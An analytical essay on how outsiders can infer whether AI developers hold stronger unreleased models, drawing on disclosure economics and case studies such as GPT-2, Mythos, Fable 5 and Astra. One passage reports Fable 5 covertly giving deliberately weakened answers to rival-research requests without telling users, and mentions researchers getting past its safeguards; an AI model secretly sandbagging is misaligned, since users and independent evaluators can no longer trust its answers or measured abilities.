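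If serving cost decides what a company sells, neither its strong releases nor its modest ones are a good guide to what it holds in reserve. OpenAI's releases between GPT-4 and its first reasoning model, o1, are an example. Cloutier and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as efforts to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. Buck dates Q*, the internal project that led to o1, to November 2023 at the latest, ten months before the public could use o1. Anyone who inferred from the modest launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 that OpenAI had nothing better was overlooking its most important research. Q* may have been an early experiment in November 2023, so it is less clear that OpenAI already had a stronger working model.

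Real companies probably combine these rules. The public level is then the lowest of several limits, one of which is the hidden level itself. A strong release implies a stronger model in reserve only if some other limit probably held the company back. Outsiders who say that a developer "must have something better" should be able to name that limit and give a reason to think the released model was close to it.

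### What economists infer from silence

A developer can announce a model without releasing it. Economists have studied a similar choice since the early 1980s, asking what buyers should believe when a seller could prove a product's quality but chooses not to.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may stay silent or state only a minimum. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller gives no number, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, the seller does best to reveal the exact number. In what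 economists call unravelling, the seller with the best box speaks up first, then the second best has a reason to, and so on down.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer's opinion ends up at least as favourable as the full truth would make it. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. A rational buyer's opinions are also correct on average, so they can never be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

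If AI companies were like these sellers, outsiders could treat silence as evidence of weakness, because a company with a remarkable internal model would publish its scores to impress investors. This reasoning supports the claim that no undisclosed model exists, but not that no held-back model exists, because a company can impress investors by announcing a model that it does not sell.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Readers of a launch announcement are in much the same position. If a company reports ten of fifty benchmark scores, readers should assume the other forty are less flattering.

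Unravelling fails if buyers are unsure whether the seller has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, describe the model that grew from that work. In that model, the manager may have learned nothing, and a manager who has learned nothing cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news.

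The apple box shows how much difference this makes. Let the number of apples be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and let *p* be the probability that the seller has counted them. A seller who has counted will speak only if the true number is above *t*, the number that buyers would assume after silence. Silent sellers are either uninformed, with an average of 50 apples, or informed with fewer than *t*, and an average of *t*/2. For buyers to be right on average,

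*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

If *p* is 50%, *t* is about 41, so an informed seller with 40 apples stays silent and buyers pay for 41. About 29% of silent sellers are hiding something. If *p* is 90%, *t* falls to 24 and the share of silent sellers hiding something rises to 68%. If *p* is 100%, *t* is zero, which is Grossman's result.

In all of these models, though, sellers hide only poor results, so a seller with 95 apples always says so. Uncertainty about whether a company has finished an AI model can explain why silence is ambiguous, but not why a company would conceal its greatest success. A company has reason to do that only if disclosure would harm it. Guttman and colleagues trace one line of research on this motive to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, who assumed that disclosure itself is expensive. For AI companies, the greater harm is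 probably that disclosure helps competitors.

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models an innovator that discovers a cheaper way to make a product, then decides whether to patent it and how much of the method to disclose. A competitor infers the size of the whole advance from the disclosure and decides whether to copy the disclosed part. If the innovator has a patent, the competitor may have to pay damages for copying. The innovator wants to look strong, because a competitor facing a strong rival produces less, but disclosing more of the method also makes the competitor stronger.

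The innovator's best policy depends on the size of the advance. It patents a small advance and discloses all of it, and the competitor doesn't copy it. It patents a medium-sized one but keeps part of the method secret, and the competitor copies what was disclosed and faces expected damages that work like a licence fee. When legal protection is weak enough, the innovator doesn't patent the largest advances and relies mainly on secrecy.

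For the largest advances in Anton and Yao's model, each additional unit of cost saving leads the innovator to disclose half a unit more and keep half a unit more secret. If AI developers released capability in the same proportion, a release five points stronger than expected would imply that the developer's best internal model was ten points stronger than expected and that the gap between the two was five points wider. Nobody has shown that they do, and Anton and Yao's model concerns production costs in a market with two firms. Still, it shows that a strong release can be evidence of a larger gap even without a danger threshold, provided that the company fears imitation.

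In the theory, the competitor still infers the full size of the advance from what the innovator discloses. The innovator hides how its method works, but not that it has a large lead. The closest equivalent among AI companies is a model that the developer has announced but not released, so the theory is weaker evidence that unannounced models exist.

### Which assumptions fit AI companies

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Outsiders know that a frontier company is always training something, but they often don't know whether a particular model has finished training or how well it did in tests, so Dye's version fits better. Still, frequent releases make silence more suspicious than it was in 2023, because a company that finishes a model every two months usually has a recent result it could report. Guttman and colleagues add a reason not to read much into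 a short silence. In their two-period version of the model, a manager with one piece of news may wait in case better news arrives, and investors value a single piece of news more highly when the manager discloses it late.

Grossman contrasts a count of oranges, which any buyer can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can check. A benchmark score for a model that no outsider can run is closer to the doctor's claim, whereas readers can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that found it.

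The assumption that disclosure doesn't hurt the developer fits worst. Competitors learn from even a bare announcement that a goal is achievable, and a release gives them outputs to train on. Anton and Yao's condition of weak property rights is plausible, because legal protection is limited in practice if competitors can collect those outputs through ordinary accounts. Announcing a model without releasing it keeps the outputs from competitors but still shows them that the goal is achievable.

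Grossman's seller also addresses only one kind of listener, whereas an AI company's announcement reaches customers, investors, competitors and regulators. Investors may welcome a very capable model, while regulators may ask whether it is safe. A company could therefore stay silent to hide either something disappointing or something alarming. Outsiders who don't know a company's habits should change their estimate very little when it says nothing. They can infer more when a company that regularly publishes scores for its internal models stops doing so.

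### Pressures for and against release

AI researchers disagree about whether the pressures to release strong models will outweigh the pressures to keep them internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked each participant whether, if someone developed AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research, organisations would deploy those models or keep them internal, and what they would use them for.

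Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 said it would depend on the company, government action or similar conditions. By "internal" they generally meant closed to the public and customers, but not necessarily to government agencies. The abstract makes a looser claim, that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

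Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews mentioned each reason.

| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and preventing the ability from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Release | 6 |
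| Outside customers' specialist knowledge | Release | 4 |
| Secrets will leak anyway | Release | 3 |

According to the argument from computing power, a chip that is answering customers' questions can't be used for research. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would have to charge customers a great deal for selling access to be more profitable than using the model in-house. Acharya and Delaney make the related point that internal models increasingly do the research that goes into the next generation.

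Security concerns include both misuse and copying. Some participants expected companies not to trust outsiders with the technology. A PhD student predicted that companies would train a large base model and distil it into the cheaper models they sell, but keep the large model to themselves because it was expensive to run and others could distil it too. This prediction combines the serving-cost rule with Anton and Yao's fear of imitation. If the prediction is right, a surprisingly good cheap model is evidence that its developer has a stronger one.

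Money was the most common reason to expect release. A startup founder argued that secrecy is less likely than people think, because "holding a model back is expensive" and companies have to show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. A researcher at a frontier company thought that developers would gain more from trade than from trying to automate everything themselves, since they know far less than their customers about every field except AI. The same researcher expected the US government to step in if a company kept such a system to itself, saying the FBI "would raid them". Recruitment probably also encourages release, because researchers want to join the company with the best models, though a published result may attract them as effectively as a product.

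These pressures change at different rates as models improve. Customers pay for almost any useful improvement, so revenue is a reason to release even a slightly better model. The research advantage of withholding a model becomes large only when the model can do work such as designing experiments. A company could therefore release models quickly for years, then start holding them back once they passed some level of research ability, and its earlier record would give outsiders little warning.

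The interviews are evidence of what researchers expected rather than what companies do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed. They found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through referrals, so the sample leans towards people who already think about the subject. Only seven worked at a frontier company at the time. One author sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic's model Claude classified each participant's overall position. The number of interviews that mention a reason doesn't measure how much it influences company decisions. Still, the most frequent reasons on each side came up almost equally often, which counts against treating commercial pressure as decisive.

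### Whether rivals catch up too quickly for a hidden lead to last

Some people accept that companies want to keep a lead secret but doubt that they can. Employees change jobs, spies steal files, and researchers at different companies discover the same things independently. If rivals match every advance within a few months, no developer could stay far ahead of the public for long.

Open-weight models provide most of the evidence, because anyone can download and test them. Cloutier and colleagues divide language models into three eras with different benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the first era, Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1-preview in 8.5 months. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and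 colleagues conclude that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the catch-up time halves with each era.

The direction of the trend is plausible, but the halving rests on only three eras and on the choice of starting model. An open model took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of 29% rather than half. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can train for public benchmarks. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, yet they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

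Epoch AI uses a different method and finds no such narrowing. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This method produced the four-month lag mentioned earlier, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher, rather than close enough that measurement error could explain the difference. Open models therefore take four to six months to match a released model, depending on the method, and it is unclear whether they are getting faster.

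These figures are hard to use here because both studies compare released models with other released models. Epoch AI lists this among its study's limitations and notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. If the best open model scores 160 and the best closed model on sale scores 168, the measured difference is eight points whether the closed developer's best unreleased model scores 169 or 180.

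Measuring a lead from the release date also leaves out any period in which the developer was ahead in private. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, counting from OpenAI's release of the model in September 2024. Counting from November 2023, when Q* already existed, gives about 18 months, though this may exaggerate the lead because the early version of Q* was probably weaker than o1-preview.

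Cloutier and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that open models may seem to catch up faster because closed developers now spend longer on testing before release. They reply that such delays aren't new. GPT-4's seven-month delay was longer than Mythos Preview's, which they put at about 114 days if its training ended in mid-February 2026. This is a good reply to the claim that longer delays explain the trend, but it doesn't address models that never reach the public in any form.

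Distillation, one of the main ways to catch up, also works poorly against a held-back model. It requires training on the model's outputs, which outsiders can't get from an internal model unless someone steals them. Buck notes that open-weight developers have probably relied on distillation to a substantial degree, so their scores make their methods look closer to the frontier than they are. Without a stronger model's outputs, they would presumably take longer to match it.

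Ideas can spread without access to the model, but they don't always. According to Buck, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text, before DeepMind published them. Several companies had discovered them independently. However, OpenAI kept quiet about reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Buck has heard that its staff wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it. Such a lead can last for many months without anyone noticing, including the people who have it.

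The catch-up argument is strongest against the idea that a company is holding back a single model. If rivals gain 14 points a year, they close a five-point lead in a little over four months, and if the company has stopped improving, its hidden model is then no longer ahead. The argument is much weaker if the company keeps improving and always has internal models a few months ahead of its products, because by the time rivals match one internal model, the company can have a better one.

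Competition may also matter less when one company is far ahead, because a company confident of a large lead could delay a release without fearing that a rival would take its customers. OpenAI had such a lead while it was preparing GPT-4, but Buck doubts that it could wait as long now. He expects insiders' information advantage to shrink in the near term as companies hurry to release, but to grow if one company gets far ahead, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its own research.

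## What the form of a release reveals

Developers seldom publish their rules for deciding what to release, but outsiders can see who gets a model, how long everyone else waits, which requests the public version refuses, and which promised models never appear. People often read these as signs that a developer is holding back a stronger model. The outcomes of several past cases are now known, and the guesses people made at the time were more accurate in some than in others.

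### Restricted and staged release

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed. The company published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had announced the full model in February, so people knew then that it had a better model than the public one. There is no sign that it also had a model much stronger than the full GPT-2, and it didn't present GPT-3 until May 2020. The withheld model was also within others' reach, since two researchers from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August 2019.

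Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because its history is documented almost from the start. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The company had never before arranged such a review ahead of internal deployment. Mythos then remained undisclosed for 30 days.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described a fully trained model that was larger and more capable than Opus, Anthropic's top tier at the time, and expensive to run. Anthropic planned to offer it first to organisations that defend software, because it thought the model was far ahead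 of any other at cyberattacks. When Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model.

The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. It offered Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available. It hoped to sell other models of the same class once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs, and intended to test new filters on a less risky Opus model first.

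The restriction suggested that Anthropic had a model too capable to sell, though cost, which the draft had mentioned, and publicity were also plausible reasons. According to a footnote in the system card, the restriction was not required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic's managers chose it, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Outsiders who relied on the published policy to predict which models Anthropic would hold back would have been wrong about this one.

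Cost probably mattered somewhat. Partners who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. When Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale in June, it charged $10 and $50. Even then, it warned subscribers that their included access would end after two weeks and would not return until it had more computing capacity. But a company that is short of chips can raise its price or cap usage and still sell to anyone. Anthropic selected organisations by the kind of work they did, restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity, and gave away up to $100 million in credits. Those terms make more sense as a precaution against misuse than as a way of saving chips.

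The publicity explanation is harder to dismiss. *Behold Mythos!* recalls "months of headlines that teased" a model with extraordinary abilities, and a restricted release lets a company advertise abilities that almost nobody can check. Anthropic did offer some evidence that outsiders could verify. It described three flaws that Mythos Preview had found and programmers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a text. Once Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the same text in April. A matching hash proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw by then, but not that the model found it without human help.

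On 9 June, fifteen weeks after the model's first internal use, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners, so the public could judge for itself. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 beat nearly every other public model he had used by a considerable margin. The April claim of a large advance was therefore true, even if it also brought publicity.

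In its June system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. So for a short time, filters aside, the company had no better model than the one it was selling. By August it had disclosed Model 2, a stronger model that it did not plan to release.

### One model sold as two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but different safeguards. In Fable 5, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe finds signs of hacking, it passes the conversation to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Other classifiers look for requests about biology and chemistry or attempts at distillation. After a block, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user.

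Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. In cybersecurity, however, the classifiers fired on every evaluation Anthropic tried, so Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because they would mostly have measured Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did substantially better than Opus 4.8 on all the cybersecurity tests in the Anthropic system card.

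A broad benchmark barely registers a difference of this kind. Suppose the underlying model solves 80% of tasks in every field and the fallback model solves 40%. If 8% of the benchmark's tasks trigger the fallback, the public version scores

0.92 × 80% + 0.08 × 40% = 76.8%

Fable 5, the public model, scores 3.2 percentage points lower overall than Mythos 5, the private one, but in hacking, the blocked field, the score drops by half. An outsider who looked only at the average would correctly conclude that Fable 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 for general work, but would miss a very large gap in hacking. The gap between the two models was close to zero for drafting a contract, but for finding software flaws it was about as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

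Users could see when Claude Fable 5 handed over a request about hacking or biology, but at launch they could not see a further restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the model gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, to requests for work that might help rival developers build frontier models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours, AI researchers accused the company of secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, so that flagged requests also fall back to an Opus model.

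An independent tester who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research on launch day could therefore have scored it too low, with nothing in the answers to indicate the error. Anthropic's staff had the same model without that handicap. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. A public model's poor result in a sensitive field so shows only the minimum that its developer can do there. If the developer has documented a filter in that field, the result may be almost no evidence of the underlying model's ability.

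Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls on them after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check customers' nationality in real time. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. During the 19 days in between, Opus 4.8 was again the best model an ordinary customer could use, so the capability gap jumped even though nobody had trained a new model.

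Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify, so the withdrawal was not evidence that Fable 5 was stronger than people had thought. The government may still have had good reason to worry about a safeguard that could be bypassed on a strong model. But an outsider who knew only that the models were missing might have suspected a dangerous new ability.

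### Delayed release

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model counts as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing.

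This looks like the danger-threshold rule, with the threshold named in advance. But saying you "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the threshold is weaker than saying it has. A company that holds a model back whenever it is unsure will sometimes hold back one that is below the threshold. At that point, outsiders could infer that Astra was probably better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on sale, which OpenAI had rated one level lower. They could infer much less about Astra's other abilities.

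The delay also had other possible causes. A company can cite safety to hide that a model isn't finished, and some waiting would have been normal anyway. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes a June executive order that asked AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. A company following the order could have waited about that long whatever its tests had found, so the length of the delay barely helps distinguish between the explanations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration about its plans to delay, which supports the fact of the delay but not any particular reason for it.

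The test results are more useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's stated reason for the delay was therefore very likely real.

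Like Fable 5, the public version of Astra doesn't offer everything the underlying model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, but OpenAI reserved its advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and, later, approved defenders. OpenAI measured the published cybersecurity scores with that special access, so ordinary customers can't reproduce them.

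OpenAI's staff had been working with Astra in the meantime. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as writing on 5 September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had risen so much that the company would launch some products at its autumn developer conference instead of in mid-2027. His statement is good evidence of routine internal use, which a test score alone would not provide. It is a weak measure of how much better Astra was, because Sottiaux was promoting a product that had gone on sale two days earlier, and moving a launch forward by six months does not mean that the model was six months ahead.

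By then, staff could also have had the same advantage again. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI said that on 28 August it had restarted a large reinforcement learning run, part of its work on future versions of Astra. A week after the post, when customers had had Astra for five days, OpenAI credited a mathematical proof to a next-generation model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The people who guessed that OpenAI had a stronger model than the one it was releasing were right, but the evidence for this came from OpenAI's remarks about its training and results. The delay wasn't evidence of a successor, because a delay is evidence about the delayed model.

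### Models that never arrive

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised a larger Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. By the autumn it had dropped the model from its public plans, and it never released one under that name. Outsiders offered two main explanations. Bloomberg reported in November that the model had done better than its predecessor in tests, but by less than Anthropic had hoped given its size and cost. SemiAnalysis wrote in December that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it had performed well, but that the company had found it more valuable as a source of training data and feedback for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than as a product.

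SemiAnalysis's story appealed to people because a distilled model is cheaper to serve than its teacher. If the story was right, the product's absence was a sign of strength.

The following month, Amodei denied that a larger model had helped to train 3.5 Sonnet. This contradicts the central part of SemiAnalysis's account, but not its claim that Anthropic had finished a good 3.5 Opus. Both accounts could be literally true if Amodei meant the June version of Sonnet and SemiAnalysis meant the revised October version. However, Amodei added that he was contradicting rumours, and denying a rumour about one version with a true statement about the other would have been misleading.

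Amodei knew how Anthropic had trained the model, while SemiAnalysis named no source. But he also had a motive to deny that Opus taught Sonnet, because he was arguing that Sonnet had been fairly cheap to train, and the cost of a larger teacher would have weakened that argument. On balance, his denial deserves more weight than SemiAnalysis's claim. Whether a strong 3.5 Opus ever existed remains unknown. The release of Anthropic's next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 doesn't settle this, since the company had had nearly a year to improve its methods.

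Meta's experience with Llama 4 Behemoth shows that a developer can use a large model as a teacher and still be disappointed with it. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. It had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta reported that it beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several mathematics and science tests. Meta had also used it to help train Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model released on the day Behemoth was announced. An outsider could have given the same account of Behemoth that SemiAnalysis had given of 3.5 Opus, with better evidence, because Meta had confirmed the distillation.

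Meta reportedly withheld Behemoth because its performance was disappointing. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model, and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance over earlier versions to justify a release. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and that senior staff had discussed abandoning it. Meta had still not released it by the end of the autumn.

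When a developer promises a model and then drops it, the default explanation should probably be disappointing results. Companies announce models they expect to be proud of, and they have strong commercial reasons to release them. A developer that drops a good model to use it privately gives up revenue and looks as if it has failed, which can be worthwhile but should be rarer. Outsiders can look for evidence in what the company does next. If it has a strong large model in private use, its smaller models should improve unusually fast for their size and price, and it should be able to launch a large one soon after a rival does. If the large model failed, the company is more likely to reorganise the team, change its training methods or start again under a new name. Meta set up a new AI laboratory that summer and spent heavily on recruiting researchers from its competitors.

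### The cautious company with a better model

Google was the most common example of a company that had better AI than it would show. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but let outsiders try it only in a few narrow demonstrations. After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders told staff that a company of its size had to be more cautious than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Many people took this to mean that Google could match or beat ChatGPT whenever it chose.

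Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 with an advertisement that contained a factual error about a space telescope. When the public got access in March, reviewers generally found Bard weaker than ChatGPT. In an interview later that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared Bard to a tuned-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars. He said Google had more capable models and would soon switch Bard to them.

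Google launched Bard with a small version of LaMDA so that it could serve more users with the same computing power. It had already described a much larger model, PaLM, in April 2022, and in May 2023 it moved Bard to PaLM's successor, PaLM 2. Bard's weak debut was therefore a poor guide to what Google held in reserve, as expected when a developer chooses a model that takes less computing power to serve.

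But Google held less in reserve than its reputation suggested. When the research group LMSYS added a version of PaLM 2 to its chatbot ranking, which is based on blind votes by users, the model came sixth, below GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was not the largest version of PaLM 2, so the ranking may understate what Google had. Still, Google did not present a model as a match for GPT-4 across the board until Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. Its search business appeared to be under threat, so it had strong reason to release a better model sooner if it had one.

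The belief that a cautious company has a better model therefore contains two claims: that the model is better than the one the company has released, and that it is better than the one a rival has released. Google did have a better model than the one it was offering the public, but it doesn't seem to have had a better one than its rival was offering. Caution can explain why a company releases a weaker model than it has. It poorly explains why the company's product is weaker than a rival's after the rival's has succeeded and the company has hurried to respond. Anyone who makes the same argument about a quiet developer today should say which claim they mean.

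LaMDA also shows that early research can give a misleading impression of a lead. In May 2021 Google may well have had the best conversational model in the world. By early 2023 OpenAI had spent several months learning from how millions of people used ChatGPT, and Google had no comparable experience. A company that avoids releasing products may take longer to learn how to make good ones.

### An announced pause on releases

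In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company separately decided to delay pretraining its next model until January. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's assurance that no safety or security incident caused the pretraining delay.

Normally, when a developer with a fast release schedule goes quiet, this is some evidence that it has nothing ready. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a company has a finished model better than the one it sells. They believe that a company with such a model would release it within two months 90% of the time, and that a company without one can't release anything better. If two months pass without a release, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, because silence has a 10% chance if the model exists and is certain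 if it doesn't. The probability that the model exists falls from 60% to 13%:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.13

Under a pause, the company releases nothing whether it has an excellent new model or none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and outsiders' probability stays at 60%.

Observers may not fully believe the announcement. If they think it has an 80% chance of stopping a release, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82, and two months of silence lowers the probability only to 55%. Silence would become informative again only if the company were quite likely to break its word.

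The pause itself doesn't prove that Anthropic has a frightening new model. Amodei tied it to the quality of Anthropic's filters, which can be inadequate for a model only slightly better than the current one, or even for the current one if attackers have improved. Outsiders can infer that the safeguards are too weak for the model's dangerous abilities, but they can't tell whether this is because the abilities are unusually strong or the safeguards are unusually weak. Anthropic does have a stronger model than Claude Fable 5.2, but outsiders know this from the capability curves it published in December, not from the pause.

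The pause can widen the gap, because the public level stays fixed while the hidden level can keep rising. At 14 ECI points a year, each month of the pause adds as much as 1.2 points. The delay to pretraining reduces that growth by slowing the arrival of the next generation. So does Anthropic's move of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which the essay mentions and RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Neither stops reinforcement learning on models that Anthropic has already pretrained, so the gap will probably widen over the winter, though by less than 1.2 points a month.

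Other kinds of evidence remain useful during a pause. If Anthropic gives selected partners a new model, their results will provide some evidence of its capabilities. A new small model that matched Fable 5.2 at a fraction of the price would suggest that it was distilled from a stronger model. When the pause ends, the first release may combine several months of progress, and outsiders could mistake that jump for a sudden acceleration.

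### Telling the explanations apart

In most of these cases, the form of the release fitted at least two explanations, and a further observation showed which was correct. The table lists each pattern with the observation most likely to distinguish between its explanations.

| Pattern | Tempting inference | Rival explanation | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release (GPT-2, Mythos Preview) | The model is too capable to sell | It costs too much to serve, or the developer wants publicity | Whether the developer selects customers by purpose or by price, and whether outsiders can check any of its results |
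| Public model does poorly in one sensitive field (Fable 5 in cybersecurity) | The developer is weak in that field | Filters block the model or pass the work to a weaker one | Scores from partners who use the same model without the filters |
| Sudden withdrawal (Fable 5 in June 2026) | The developer or government found a dangerous new ability | A legal order, or a fault in the safeguards | Whether weaker models can do the same thing |
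| Delay on safety grounds (Astra) | The model crossed a danger threshold | The model is unfinished, or a government review takes that long anyway | Test results at release, especially on tasks newer than the training data |
| Promised model never appears (Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth) | The developer keeps it for private use | Its results were disappointing | Whether the developer's smaller models improve unusually fast, or it restarts the project |
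| Cautious company with a weak product (Google in early 2023) | It could beat its rivals if it chose to | It has a better model than its product, but not a better one than its rivals | What it releases in the months after a rival threatens its main business |
| Announced pause on releases (Anthropic, November 2026) | It has an alarming new model, or has run out of progress | The policy would produce the same silence either way | Published internal scores, partners' results, or a surprisingly strong small model |

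## What companies disclose about unreleased models

When a developer's release pattern leaves unclear whether it has a stronger unreleased model, the developer can settle the question by saying so. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it confirmed that it had a stronger model than Claude Mythos 5. But a company making such a statement chooses which models to describe and how to measure them, and outsiders can rarely run the model to check.

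### Model 2

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July.

Anthropic has described two unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Staff used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps on its own. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

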